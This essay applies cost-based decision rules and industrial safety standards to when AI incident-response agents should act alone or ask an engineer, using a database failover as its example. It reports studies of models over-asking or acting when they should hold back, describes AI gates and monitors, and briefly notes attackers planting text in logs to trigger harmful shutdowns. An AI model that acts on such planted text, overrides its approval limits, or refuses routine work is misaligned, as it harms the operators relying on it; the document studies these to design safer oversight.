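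Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The players missed one threat in three. They approved the most deceptive command 64.7% of the time, although they could see in a log just above the prompt that it would send data to an outside server.

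Players also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In an incident, a person who refuses whatever looks unfamiliar would avoid needless interventions but would also miss some that were needed. The error rates do not apply to real work, because about a third of the commands in the game were threats and the players knew they were being tested.

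Asking often also leaves agents idle. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) takes its headline figure from Anthropic's study of its own staff, and the figure refers to time in interactive sessions. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that this counts a person who has gone home for the night as a delay. Even non-technical staff would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, which is a more useful finding for approval.

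New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they use it more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's figures reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

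This looks like a change from checking every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. It may suit a coding task that takes an hour and leaves the old version intact. An observer has much less chance to interrupt a failover, because the traffic may have moved before anyone objects.

### Loss of practice

A person tires during a shift, and over months or years may also lose the knowledge that made their check worth having. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. If agents resolve those incidents, people will face only the unfamiliar and severe ones, with less practice than before.

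Kalache takes the argument from Lisanne Bainbridge, a human factors researcher who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators whose work is mostly automated need more skill and training than their predecessors, because they handle only the abnormal situations. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control and practice in simulators.

Kalache's example is TransAsia Airways Flight 235. Shortly after takeoff, the propeller on the aircraft's right engine automatically turned its blades edge-on to the air and stopped producing thrust. The aircraft could have flown on with its left engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures regularly, so the accident is also a reason not to expect too much from training.

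Keeping an Approve button does not solve this. Palcuie asks what an engineer learns if Claude found the error and suggested the rollback, and the engineer only approved it. Junior engineers miss the easy incidents that would have taught them. Senior engineers no longer suffer from recurring faults, so they lose a strong reason to remove the causes.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree about the remedy. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the growing volume of work, and want engineers to design the limits on agents and judge their performance instead. Yet when Google's own agent cannot find a cause, or a case falls outside its limits, it hands the case and its full investigation to an engineer. The investigation helps, but the engineer still receives the cases that were hardest for the agent.

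Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve an incident will fall while the time for complex ones rises sharply. No data support this forecast yet, and Kalache's employer, Rootly, has helped to develop an incident simulator. Companies could check the forecast by recording times for complex incidents separately, since a single average would hide the effect. A team that relies on human approval could also have its engineers handle some routine incidents without the agent, accepting slower repairs in exchange for practice.

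### When a question protects and when it only delays

Agents can ask far more often than they need to. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave small open models simple requests such as sending the draft addressed to Sam. Four of the five model families asked which item was meant on more than 80% of clear requests, such as when only one draft was addressed to Sam. In those four, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity that the request was unambiguous, even though the model asked.

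The rates do not describe AI agents in general, because Zavattari and colleagues chose families that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted directly, and the models were much smaller than those that handle production incidents. But the experiment isolates questions that cannot protect anyone, because the agent already has the answer. Adding an instruction to the prompt, the obvious fix, increased the burden on the simulated supervisor.

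Google's agent acts alone on minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations, which gives it more freedom than the agent in Lee's summary. A separate safety service checks each proposed action against current conditions. For example, taking a group of servers offline may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous at the busiest hour. If the risk is unusually high, the service stops the agent from acting alone and sends the proposal to a person. Engineers are asked less often this way, but the approach relies on the service recognising a dangerous situation.

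Asking a person helps protect the online shop when that person knows something the agent doesn't. If the database slows down while a colleague in accounting is at work, the agent may learn from one message that a large report is running and will finish in four minutes. It could have studied the graphs for much longer without learning that. The same message is less useful when sent at 3 a.m. to an engineer who knows nothing about the report, because the engineer will look at the same graphs while half asleep.

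If the disk is reporting hardware errors, the standby is up to date and customers' payments are failing, the engineer has little to add. A careful engineer would check the same facts and approve the failover, and a tired one would approve it without checking. Meanwhile, the shop loses 50 payments for every minute the agent waits.

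## The case for a threshold set by the cost of each error

The shop loses those payments only if the disk is failing. If the accounting report is slowing the database instead, waiting a few minutes does almost no harm and spares the shop a needless failover. A third view is therefore that neither acting nor deferring should be the default. The agent should estimate how likely it is that the shop needs the action, then choose the option with the smallest average loss. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 for this way of deciding when software should act and when it should involve its user, as Wang, Liu and Wang recount in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026).

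### The rule

Let p be the probability that the shop needs a failover, W the harm of a needless intervention and M the harm of a missed one. An agent that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × W on average. Doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > W / (W + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, the agent should act once it is more than 50% sure that intervention is needed. If a needless intervention does nine times as much harm as a missed one, the agent should be more than 90% sure.

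Both harms are differences between acting and not acting. Suppose a failover always costs the shop $90,000, because it cuts off payments in progress and staff then have to reconcile two sets of records, while a failing disk costs $150,000 in lost sales if nobody deals with it. In thousands of dollars, W is 90. M is 150 − 90, or 60, because acting would have prevented the lost sales but still cost the shop 90. The threshold is 90 / (90 + 60), or 0.6. It is easy to forget to subtract the cost of the failover, which would set M at 150 and let the agent act when it was only 38% sure.

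Each action needs its own threshold, even when the evidence is the same. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate security alerts, gives more weight to catching attacks than to dismissing false alarms, on the grounds that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. That is reasonable for a verdict that an analyst will read. But if the agent isolates a server based on the same verdict, the harm from a false alarm depends on what the isolation disrupts.

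### When to ask

A question to an engineer has two costs. The first, h, is the engineer's attention, which the shop pays for whether or not the incident is real. The second, D, is the extra damage done during the wait, which arises only if the incident is real. If the engineer always decides correctly, asking costs h + p × D on average. It is cheaper than doing nothing when

p > h / (M − D)

and cheaper than acting at once when

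p < (W − h) / (W + D)

Suppose waking the engineer costs $500, so h is 0.5. At 50 payments a minute and $15 a payment, the shop loses $750 a minute, so a 20-minute wait makes D equal to 15. The lower limit is then 0.5 / 45, about 1%, and the upper limit is 89.5 / 105, about 85%. The agent should keep watching below 1%, ask between the two limits, and fail over by itself above 85%. Asking saves the most when the agent is 60% sure. It then costs $9,500 on average, compared with $36,000 for either acting or doing nothing.

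If the engineer takes a little over an hour to respond, D rises to 50 and the range for asking shrinks to between about 5% and 64%. Once the expected wait reaches 79 minutes, the range disappears and the agent should decide alone, using the original threshold of 60%.

An engineer who makes mistakes also narrows the range. Let a be the share of needed failovers that the engineer refuses and b the share of needless ones that the engineer approves. The average cost of asking becomes

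h + p × [(1 − a) × D + a × M] + (1 − p) × b × W

| Engineer | Wait | The agent should ask between |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20 minutes | 1% and 85% |
| Always right | 67 minutes | 5% and 64% |
| Wrong 10% of the time in both directions | 20 minutes | 19% and 80% |
| Wrong 10% of the time in both directions | 67 minutes | 53% and 61% |
| Approves every needed failover, refuses 13.6% of needless ones | 20 minutes | Never |

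The 10% error rate mainly raises the lower limit. When the disk is almost certainly healthy, the agent would never carry out a failover alone, but if it asks, the engineer might approve one by mistake. If engineers do so one time in ten, these mistakes cost the shop an average of $9,000 per question, far more than the $500 for waking someone. The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. If engineers were no more careful than that, the shop would do better with an agent that never asked.

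### From the reject option to learning to defer

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a version of this rule as the best policy for a pattern recognition system that may "reject" a case, meaning that it gives no answer. If there are two possible answers, and a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject whenever the probability of the first answer is between c and 1 − c. The formulas for the database give the same limits when W = M = 1, h = c and D = 0.

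To apply Chow's rule, the system doesn't need an exact probability, only one on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above the 0.8 threshold. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

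Chow gives every rejection the same penalty, as if whoever received the case were equally good at all of them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduce a method called learning to defer, which replaces that fixed penalty with the loss the next decision-maker would cause in each case. They prove that Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which that loss is constant. Their example is a program that looks for skin cancer and is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would receive these cases is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its doubts.

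An agent could apply this by recording which kinds of incidents each engineer judges well. When it is 90% sure about a suspicious disk, it might ask a database specialist but not a new colleague who would only read its summary. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, and found that it improved the combined decisions. To do the same, a company would need many recorded decisions from real engineers, and few companies have enough serious failovers to supply them.

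Incidents also happen in steps, and a wrong step can remove later options. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that timely deferral is more valuable when early errors are irreversible. If the agent fails over to a standby that is an hour behind, the shop may not be able to recover the missing payments, so W should include the value of the options the failover removes.

### Attention as a limited supply

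The 1% limit is low because a $500 question costs far less than a $60,000 loss. But waking the engineer a hundred times a week would cost $50,000, and the engineer would soon stop reading the questions. The cost of each question therefore depends on how many others the same person has to answer.

Wang and colleagues model several agents that send questions to the same person. They assign separate penalties for notifying the person, for getting an answer and for each period a task remains unfinished. An agent can search the records while its question is pending and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, so the person is notified but doesn't have to answer. The researchers prove that no ranking of questions based on each agent separately can be optimal, because every question also delays the others. In 864 artificial cases, a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair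 delay each other reduced penalties by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

Their model assumes that the person's answers are always correct. Its tasks are missing a piece of information, such as a specification for a purchase, whereas an incident may be getting worse. But the effect of sharing one person also applies to incidents. If two agents page the shop's engineer at once, the second waits longer and its D rises. If the wait is 67 minutes, the second agent should act alone once it is 64% sure, even though its own incident has not changed.

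A company that can't put a price on attention can ration it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide below a fixed limit. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) allows security analysts ten false alarms a day and compares how many attacks different detection systems find within that limit. In Canale's simulated company, simple pattern matching found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. It found almost none within the limit of ten, while the best system, which combined weak signals from linked accounts and machines, found 71%.

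Canale then let a language model close alerts before analysts saw them. The model closed 90% of the false alarms it was shown, but also between 31% and 44% of the attacks. Canale therefore limited the model's authority in advance. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The complete system found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. This design is close to the cost rule because the first limit keeps the model away from the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

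### Whether models weigh the costs

AI models do not apply a cost rule reliably on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction was for that type of case, and asked whether it would act on its answer or pass the decision to a person. They then calculated the accuracy at which each model would pass half its cases to a person. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. For two models it was above 100%, so they would tend to pass a case to a person even when the prediction was certain to be right.

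DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, which makes 75% the correct threshold. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model improved only when it had both the costs and time to reason. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly in almost every case, including on a subject it had not trained on. Without the accuracy figures it needed to estimate p, it made up its own, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

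More recent models have a similar weakness. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios about files, purchases, code and other everyday work. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the scenarios where most human annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% of those where most would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more often than any other model, yet its behaviour did not change in any of the twelve pairs of scenarios that differed in how serious a mistake would be.

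The models also checked with the user less often when they had to do the task than when they judged somebody else's proposal; for one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. So a company should measure an agent's threshold while the agent is working, since its answers when questioned may be far more cautious. Three of the models followed explicit written rules with a balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%, which is a good reason to give an agent its thresholds in writing instead of asking it to use its judgement.

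### Safety Sentry

A company can also put the threshold in a separate program. Safety Sentry (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) is a small AI model that checks each action an agent proposes and chooses one of three responses: execute, ask or refuse. It acts as a gate, so a needless question from it corresponds to a spurious trip.

To train it, Chen and colleagues ran agents on real copies of office software, including systems for code, tickets, health records and passwords. They added cases from five public benchmarks, for a total of 9,203 steps. Two language models labelled every step using a list of fourteen patterns, and the researchers settled the disagreements. "Ask" covers actions that may be fine but the agent can't justify from what it knows, for example because two files match the user's description. It also covers single actions with large, irreversible effects. "Refuse" covers actions such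 as stealing credentials or destroying audit records, even if the user wants them.

The gate assigns a probability to each of the three responses. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it ignores that option and calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The agent executes the action if q is at least a threshold, τ, and otherwise asks. An operator can change τ without retraining the model. Raising τ makes the agent ask more often, but no value of τ can turn a refusal into permission.

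Chen and colleagues name three operating points. The *autonomous* point has a low τ and limits needless questions to at most 5% of the actions that should go ahead. The *conservative* point has a high τ and lets through at most 5% of the actions that called for a question. The *balanced* point, at τ = 0.68, minimizes the sum of the two rates. The table compares the balanced results with those of some general-purpose models.

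| Model | Over-asking: asks when it should execute | Under-asking: executes when it should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.52% | 14.75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.33% | 27.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.70% | 57.79% |

DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest rate of needless questions in the comparison, so it would look like the best gate to anyone who measured only interruptions. Among 1,000 actions with the same mix as the test set, it would ask needless questions about roughly 14, and Safety Sentry about roughly 19. But DeepSeek-V3 would also let through about 196 actions that called for a question, compared with about 17 for Safety Sentry. DeepSeek-V3's errors would do less harm overall only if a needless question did about 35 times as much harm as an action carried out without the question it called for. For most companies, the missing question surely does more harm than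 the needless one.

Safety Sentry had an advantage in this comparison because Chen and colleagues trained it on their own labelling scheme, while the other models received only written instructions. On an email service they had left out of the training, it asked needlessly in 16.5% of cases and let through 7.7% of the actions it should have asked about. It still had the highest overall accuracy there, 85% compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. The check takes 1.57 seconds per step, which matters little for a failover.

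The balanced point minimises the sum of the two error rates, so it treats a percentage point of needless questions as exactly as bad as a percentage point of unapproved actions. Chen and colleagues also found a balanced point for each of three services: 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Each value again minimises that sum, so it reflects how the model's scores are distributed on that service, not how much damage a mistake there would do. Chen and colleagues present the values as stricter settings for riskier services, but with only three services, the order could be a coincidence.

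An operator who knew how much each kind of error mattered could use the same dial properly, by counting both kinds at several settings and choosing the setting with the lowest weighted total. The right setting also varies between people. Some test cases included a note about the user, such as that they wanted to confirm every irreversible change or had approved a routine one in advance. Safety Sentry was right in 87% of the cases where such a note changed the correct response, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Contradictory or outdated notes made Safety Sentry less accurate in a separate test, so someone has to keep the record of users' approvals current.

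### How plants write the choice down

Process engineers record this kind of decision before they build anything. IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification, and the first edition, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, lists 27 items the specification must contain. These include the safe state of each SIF, how quickly the system must reach it, what could cause a demand and how often designers expect one, the reading at which the function trips, how often staff will test it, and how they reset it after a shutdown.

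The specification separately limits missed demands, through the safety integrity level, and spurious trips, through the maximum spurious trip rate. Under the cost rule, by contrast, a company could accept more missed demands if that saved enough money on spurious trips. In a plant, the safety target comes first, and engineers may spend money to reduce spurious trips only if the function still meets it.

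Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, part of a software package for managing plant equipment, shows how to justify the expense of a second sensor. Suppose a faulty pressure sensor causes a spurious trip once in a hundred years, and each trip stops production for four hours at $100,000 an hour. The expected loss is 0.01 × $400,000, or $4,000 a year. If the plant adds a second sensor and trips only when both signal a trip, a single faulty sensor no longer stops production. The main remaining risk is that one cause affects both sensors, which Cenosco puts at 4% of failures. The spurious trip rate then falls to 0.0004 a year and the expected loss to $160 a year.

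The second sensor therefore saves $3,840 a year. Cenosco's example gives $2,400 because it multiplies 0.04 by 0.01 and gets 0.004 instead of 0.0004. The calculator subtracts the yearly cost of depreciation, testing and repairs from the saving, and the purchase is justified if the return on the investment exceeds 15%. If the sensor costs $10,000 to install, loses a tenth of its value each year and needs $500 a year in upkeep, the return is about 23% with the correct saving but 9% with the mistaken one, so the mistake would lead the plant to reject a sensor worth buying.

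Cenosco rarely counts safety in this calculation, because a spurious trip puts the process into a safe state. Ye objects that frequent spurious trips make operators distrust a safety function and switch it off, and that every restart is another chance for human error. A plant that counts only lost production will therefore spend too little on avoiding spurious trips.

The online shop can make the same calculation for an extra check. If reading the disk's own error counters would reduce needless failovers from one a year to one every four years, it would save 0.75 × $90,000, or $67,500 a year. As in the plant, somebody has to confirm that the check does not cause missed interventions. A dying disk may not respond, and an agent that waits for a response would fail to act when a failover is needed.

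### A specification for the database agent

A specification also has to state the conditions under which the agent may act alone. *SecODD* (2026) borrows this idea from makers of self-driving cars, who declare the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. In one of its scenarios, a security agent sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, takes this for ransomware and isolates the machine. The renaming is an approved migration that nobody told the agent about, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers are using. *SecODD* proposes reducing the agent's authority whenever information about planned work is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending the authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of machine.

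A specification for the failover function could look like this, with figures that the shop would have to replace with its own:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Demand | The primary can no longer store payments reliably; expected twice a year |
| Safe state | The standby takes all payments, the old primary takes none, and at most ten seconds of changes are missing |
| No safe state available | If the standby is further behind, the agent hands the case to an engineer |
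| Setpoints | Below 1%, keep watching; from 1% to 85%, ask; above 85%, fail over |
| No answer after 20 minutes | Fail over if more than 67% sure; otherwise page a second engineer |
| Response time | All traffic moves within two minutes of the decision |
| Missed interventions | At most one demand in ten |
| Needless interventions | At most one every two years |
| Planned work | If the agent cannot read the calendar of planned work, it asks before every failover |
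| Tests | Every month, on a copy of the system, with staged disk faults and with harmless heavy reports |
| Reset | Only an engineer may move traffic back to the old primary |
| Manual control | An engineer can start or block a failover without going through the agent |
| Bypass | Ends automatically at a time fixed in advance |

The figure of 67% follows from the same rule. After 20 minutes the shop has already lost $15,000 that a failover can't recover, so the harm the agent can still prevent has fallen from $60,000 to $45,000, and 90,000 / (90,000 + 45,000) is 0.67. An agent that simply acted when its question timed out would fail over even when it thought the disk was probably healthy.

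The shop can use its limit on needless interventions to check the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent is exactly 85% confident each time it carries out a failover alone. If that confidence is accurate, 15 in 100 of those failovers will be needless. With two real demands a year, that is about one needless failover every three years, which is within the limit. If needless failovers happen several times a year, either the agent is overconfident or the shop has far more real disk failures than it assumed. If the agent is overconfident, the shop should withdraw its permission to act alone until somebody has found out why.

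## The case that plant practice does not fit AI agents

The failover agent's specification is modelled on IEC 61511, but that standard excludes artificial intelligence from some of the equipment it covers. Sceptics can also give good reasons to apply plant methods to AI agents cautiously or not at all.

### What the standard excludes

A plant can buy a logic unit designed for safety work, or adapt a general-purpose industrial controller and justify the choice by the controller's record. IEC 61511 allows adapted controllers only at the two lowest integrity levels. For Level 2, clause 11.5.5.6 of the 2003 edition, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, requires a formal assessment showing that "the system does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". The assessment must also cover about ten other points, such as whether the program's steps run in the right order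 and how the controller responds to deliberately inserted faults.

The 2016 edition appears to keep the exclusion. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for this standard since 1994, goes through the clause in a podcast and finds the same condition. The text he reads cites the 2010 version of IEC 61508, so it can't be the 2003 edition. He calls AI "off the table" for now, but expects the committees to reconsider within a decade or so and set conditions for its use.

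Marszal reasons that plants don't need AI for this job because their safety functions have well-defined dangerous conditions. On the gas vessel, a pressure of 48 bar is a demand, and the system can detect it by comparing two numbers. A car can't detect a child behind it from any single number, and an agent can't use one to determine that a slow database has a failing disk. The lack of such a simple test makes incident response hard to specify, and is also why it needs AI.

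Engineers cannot avoid the clause by using a purpose-built logic unit. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard, doesn't permit AI either. Engineers would struggle to show that an AI system has the properties the standard expects of safety software. The system's specification is only implicit in its training data, nobody can review it for design faults as they would ordinary code, people cannot easily understand how it works, and it may behave unexpectedly.

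### What newer documents allow

In 2024, IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published technical report TR 5469, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, and a large language model that chooses its own commands probably belongs in Class III.

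The report also distinguishes several levels of use. The examples here apply them to the gas vessel.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety system and can make its decisions | A model decides when to close the inlet valve |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but doesn't make its decisions | A model checks the pressure sensor for faults |
| B | Helps people develop the safety system | A model helps to write the shutdown program |
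| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model runs the ordinary pressure control, and its mistakes cause more demands |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A model drafts production reports on a separate computer |

Class III AI has an accepted route only at Level D, where existing standards apply whatever the class.

TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. A technical specification, TS 22440, will add them. Its first part covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft in April 2026.

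IEC 61508 is also changing. The draft third edition, which BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to Class I software, and to Class II if developers also meet TS 22440. The scope of its first part mentions Class III only in a note, which allows safety integrity levels to be applied to the hardware running that software. The part on software reached the final-draft stage at IEC in June 2026.

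The blanket exclusion of AI is therefore giving way to conditional use, though probably not for the kind of AI that runs an incident-response agent. An online shop does not have to follow these standards, which mainly concern injury and environmental damage. But it should take note that specialists in automatic protection do not yet know how to show that such a model is safe enough to use in a protection system.

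### Failures that have a cause instead of a rate

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random failures come from processes such as wear and corrosion. One valve sticks while an identical valve beside it keeps working. Across many valves, these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which is the λ in the formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

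A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Only a change to something like the design or the procedures removes it. Software does not wear out, so its own failures are all systematic. Marszal points out that a software fault will affect every device of that type a plant buys, so a spare can fail together with the original.

AI models also make systematic errors. Claude, for example, repeatedly mistook a broken cache for extra traffic. Chance plays some part, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two attempts, but this misunderstanding occurs when a cache breaks rather than at a steady rate, as wear does.

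For a component with systematic faults,

PFD = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

where each w is the share of demands that arise under one set of conditions, and each f is the share of those demands that the component misses. Suppose the agent catches every failing disk that reports hardware errors and misses every one that merely slows down. If one failing disk in ten gives no error report, the PFD is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If the shop then buys new storage in which six failing disks in ten give no report, the PFD rises to 0.6, although nobody has changed the agent.

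Plants can also reduce the effect of random failures by testing more often, but this wouldn't help the agent. If a valve turns out to be less reliable than expected, the plant can shorten the time between tests, which Lundteigen describes as compensating for the poor reliability. In the formula PFD ≈ λ × T / 2, halving that time halves the PFD. Running the agent's monthly disk test every two weeks would not have this effect. If the staged disk always reports errors, the agent will pass every test and still miss disks that fail without reporting errors.

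### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more general objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that reliability and safety are different properties, even in ordinary machinery, because accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each work as specified.

One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything as it was. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil when it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. As designed, it held the water at that low rate. The reactor overheated, and a relief valve, also working as designed,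 opened and released the contents into the air.

Something similar could happen at the online shop. The agent correctly fails over from a dying disk, and engineers plan to recover the last few seconds of payments from the old primary. Before they do, a separate cost-saving program deletes the old primary because it no longer receives traffic. Neither program has malfunctioned, and the failover would count as a success in the agent's PFD and spurious trip rate.

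Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis, starts with the actions a controller can take and looks for circumstances that make each one dangerous. A controller can do harm by taking an action, failing to take it, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or too late. The shop's designers would have to find out what else reacts when a server falls idle. The method needs no failure rates, so it suits AI agents, but it depends on people thinking of the dangerous circumstances, which gets harder as the agent gains more actions.

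By Leveson's argument, a low PFD is not enough to show that an agent is safe. Reliability still matters, because if the inlet valve on the gas vessel sticks open during a real demand, the vessel may burst however carefully the designers studied the interactions.

### Many actions, new models and false signals

The SIF on the vessel closes one valve. An agent that can take five kinds of action on any of twenty machines has 100 possible steps and a million possible sequences of three steps. Nobody can test them all, or write down in advance which is right for every incident. Some incidents may have no safe state. According to TR 5469, the underlying problem with machine learning is that training data takes the place of a written specification, so engineers can't trace a particular behaviour back to a requirement.

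A plant may also keep the same valve for many years, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Lundteigen cites Exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, as suggesting that field evidence should cover 30 million operating hours in at least ten applications. With 1,000 devices in use, that takes 3.4 years. If a model is replaced after four months, more than 10,000 copies would have to run continuously to collect as many hours. A popular agent might manage this, but the next upgrade could invalidate the evidence. Retraining a model to correct one weakness can also affect its behaviour elsewhere.

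The third difference is that an attacker may provoke an intervention. A spurious trip rate treats needless trips as chance events, but an attacker can choose the busiest hour and try again the next day. An incident-response agent reads logs, error messages and tickets, which may contain text from outside the company. An attacker who can influence that text may be able to make a healthy system look broken, so that the agent shuts it down or isolates it.

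TR 5469 distinguishes malicious inputs that disrupt the software from those that lead a working model to a wrong answer. Established security standards address disrupted software, but ISO and IEC consider existing standards and good practice insufficient for misled models. Attackers can also falsify signals in a plant, but an outsider usually can't change a pressure reading by submitting text through a web form.

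### Development discipline

Defenders of plant practice can reply that the objection about failure rates rests on a misunderstanding of how engineers treat software. IEC 61508 limits systematic faults in a shutdown program by controlling how people specify, write, review and change it, rather than by relying on a failure rate. The controls become stricter at higher integrity levels. According to Lundteigen, developers must document every step of the design at all four levels, but more thoroughly at Levels 3 and 4. The standard also strongly recommends building the system from small modules with clear boundaries, and teams that don't must explain why. Independent reviewers assess the result before start-up and at intervals afterwards.

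Much of this would help with an agent, especially when its model changes. TR 5469 recommends deciding during development which events may lead to a change of model and what has to happen then. The shop could keep using one version of the model and treat any new version as an untested part, which is allowed only to propose failovers until it passes the staged tests. The shop could review changes to the agent's written instructions in the same way, since plants review changes to setpoints as well as software upgrades. The drawback is that the shop will often run an older and perhaps less capable model.

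This kind of discipline is much less effective on the model itself. It works for ordinary software because people can specify what a program should do and check the code against that specification. They can do the same for the libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations, but TR 5469 calls it very difficult for the model built on them. The shop's engineers could check every line of the surrounding code and still get a needless failover, because the mistake is in the model's judgement.

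### A simple gate outside the model

A company can instead leave the model unverified and verify something much smaller. TR 5469 describes a "safety cage", in which a conventional program keeps an AI system's output within limits that engineers have set beforehand. For the payments database, the gate could allow a failover only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The standby is at most ten seconds behind.
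- The primary has rejected at least one payment in the last minute.
- No planned work is under way.
- No failover has taken place since an engineer last reset the gate.

Each condition is either true or false, so engineers can test all 16 combinations. The gate should read directly from the database and the work calendar, because the agent's summary may contain the mistake the gate is meant to catch. The gate stays the same when the model changes. An attacker who deceives the agent must also meet the gate's conditions, and even then can cause only one failover instead of ten.

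The gates described earlier, Claude Code's auto mode and Safety Sentry, lack this simplicity because each is an AI model. TR 5469 allows an AI monitor, but designers then have to justify its independence from the system it monitors.

A simple gate could also move the agent to Level D, the only level with an accepted route for Class III. But the gate must not depend on the agent behaving well, since the report's example of Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The shop would have to design the gate as if the agent might propose a harmful failover at any moment.

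TR 5469 warns that limits can be so tight that the AI component just imitates the limiter, which removes the benefit of having it. If the gate also required a hardware error report, it would block the failover whenever a disk failed silently. With enough such rules, the shop might as well remove the agent and use the rules alone. The four rules above will let some needless failovers through, for example when a heavy accounting report makes the primary reject a payment.

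A gate can only block actions, so it cannot prevent missed interventions. For those, TR 5469 suggests a simple backup without AI. The shop could run an ordinary health check that requests a failover whenever the primary has rejected every payment for a minute, whatever the agent has concluded. Fixed rules would then handle the clearest cases, leaving only the doubtful ones to the agent's judgement.

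Leveson's objection applies to this arrangement too. If the agent and the health check both detect the same dying disk, one may move the traffic to the standby and the other may then move it back. Testing the two separately would not reveal this conflict. The rule that allows only one failover before a reset prevents it if both requests go through the gate.

### A short list of actions

Another way to make an agent easier to check is to reduce what it can do. IEC 61511 already requires more evidence for devices that give their users more freedom, as Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast. A smart pressure transmitter runs a fixed program, and users can change only its settings. An industrial controller needs more evidence because users can program it, though only in a restricted language. If users can program a device in an unrestricted language, no record of past use is enough, and the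 manufacturer must have designed the device under IEC 61508.

An agent that writes its own commands resembles the unrestricted device. Microsoft's Azure agent comes close to this. An agent that picks from a list of prepared actions is closer to the transmitter, although its model is just as hard to inspect.

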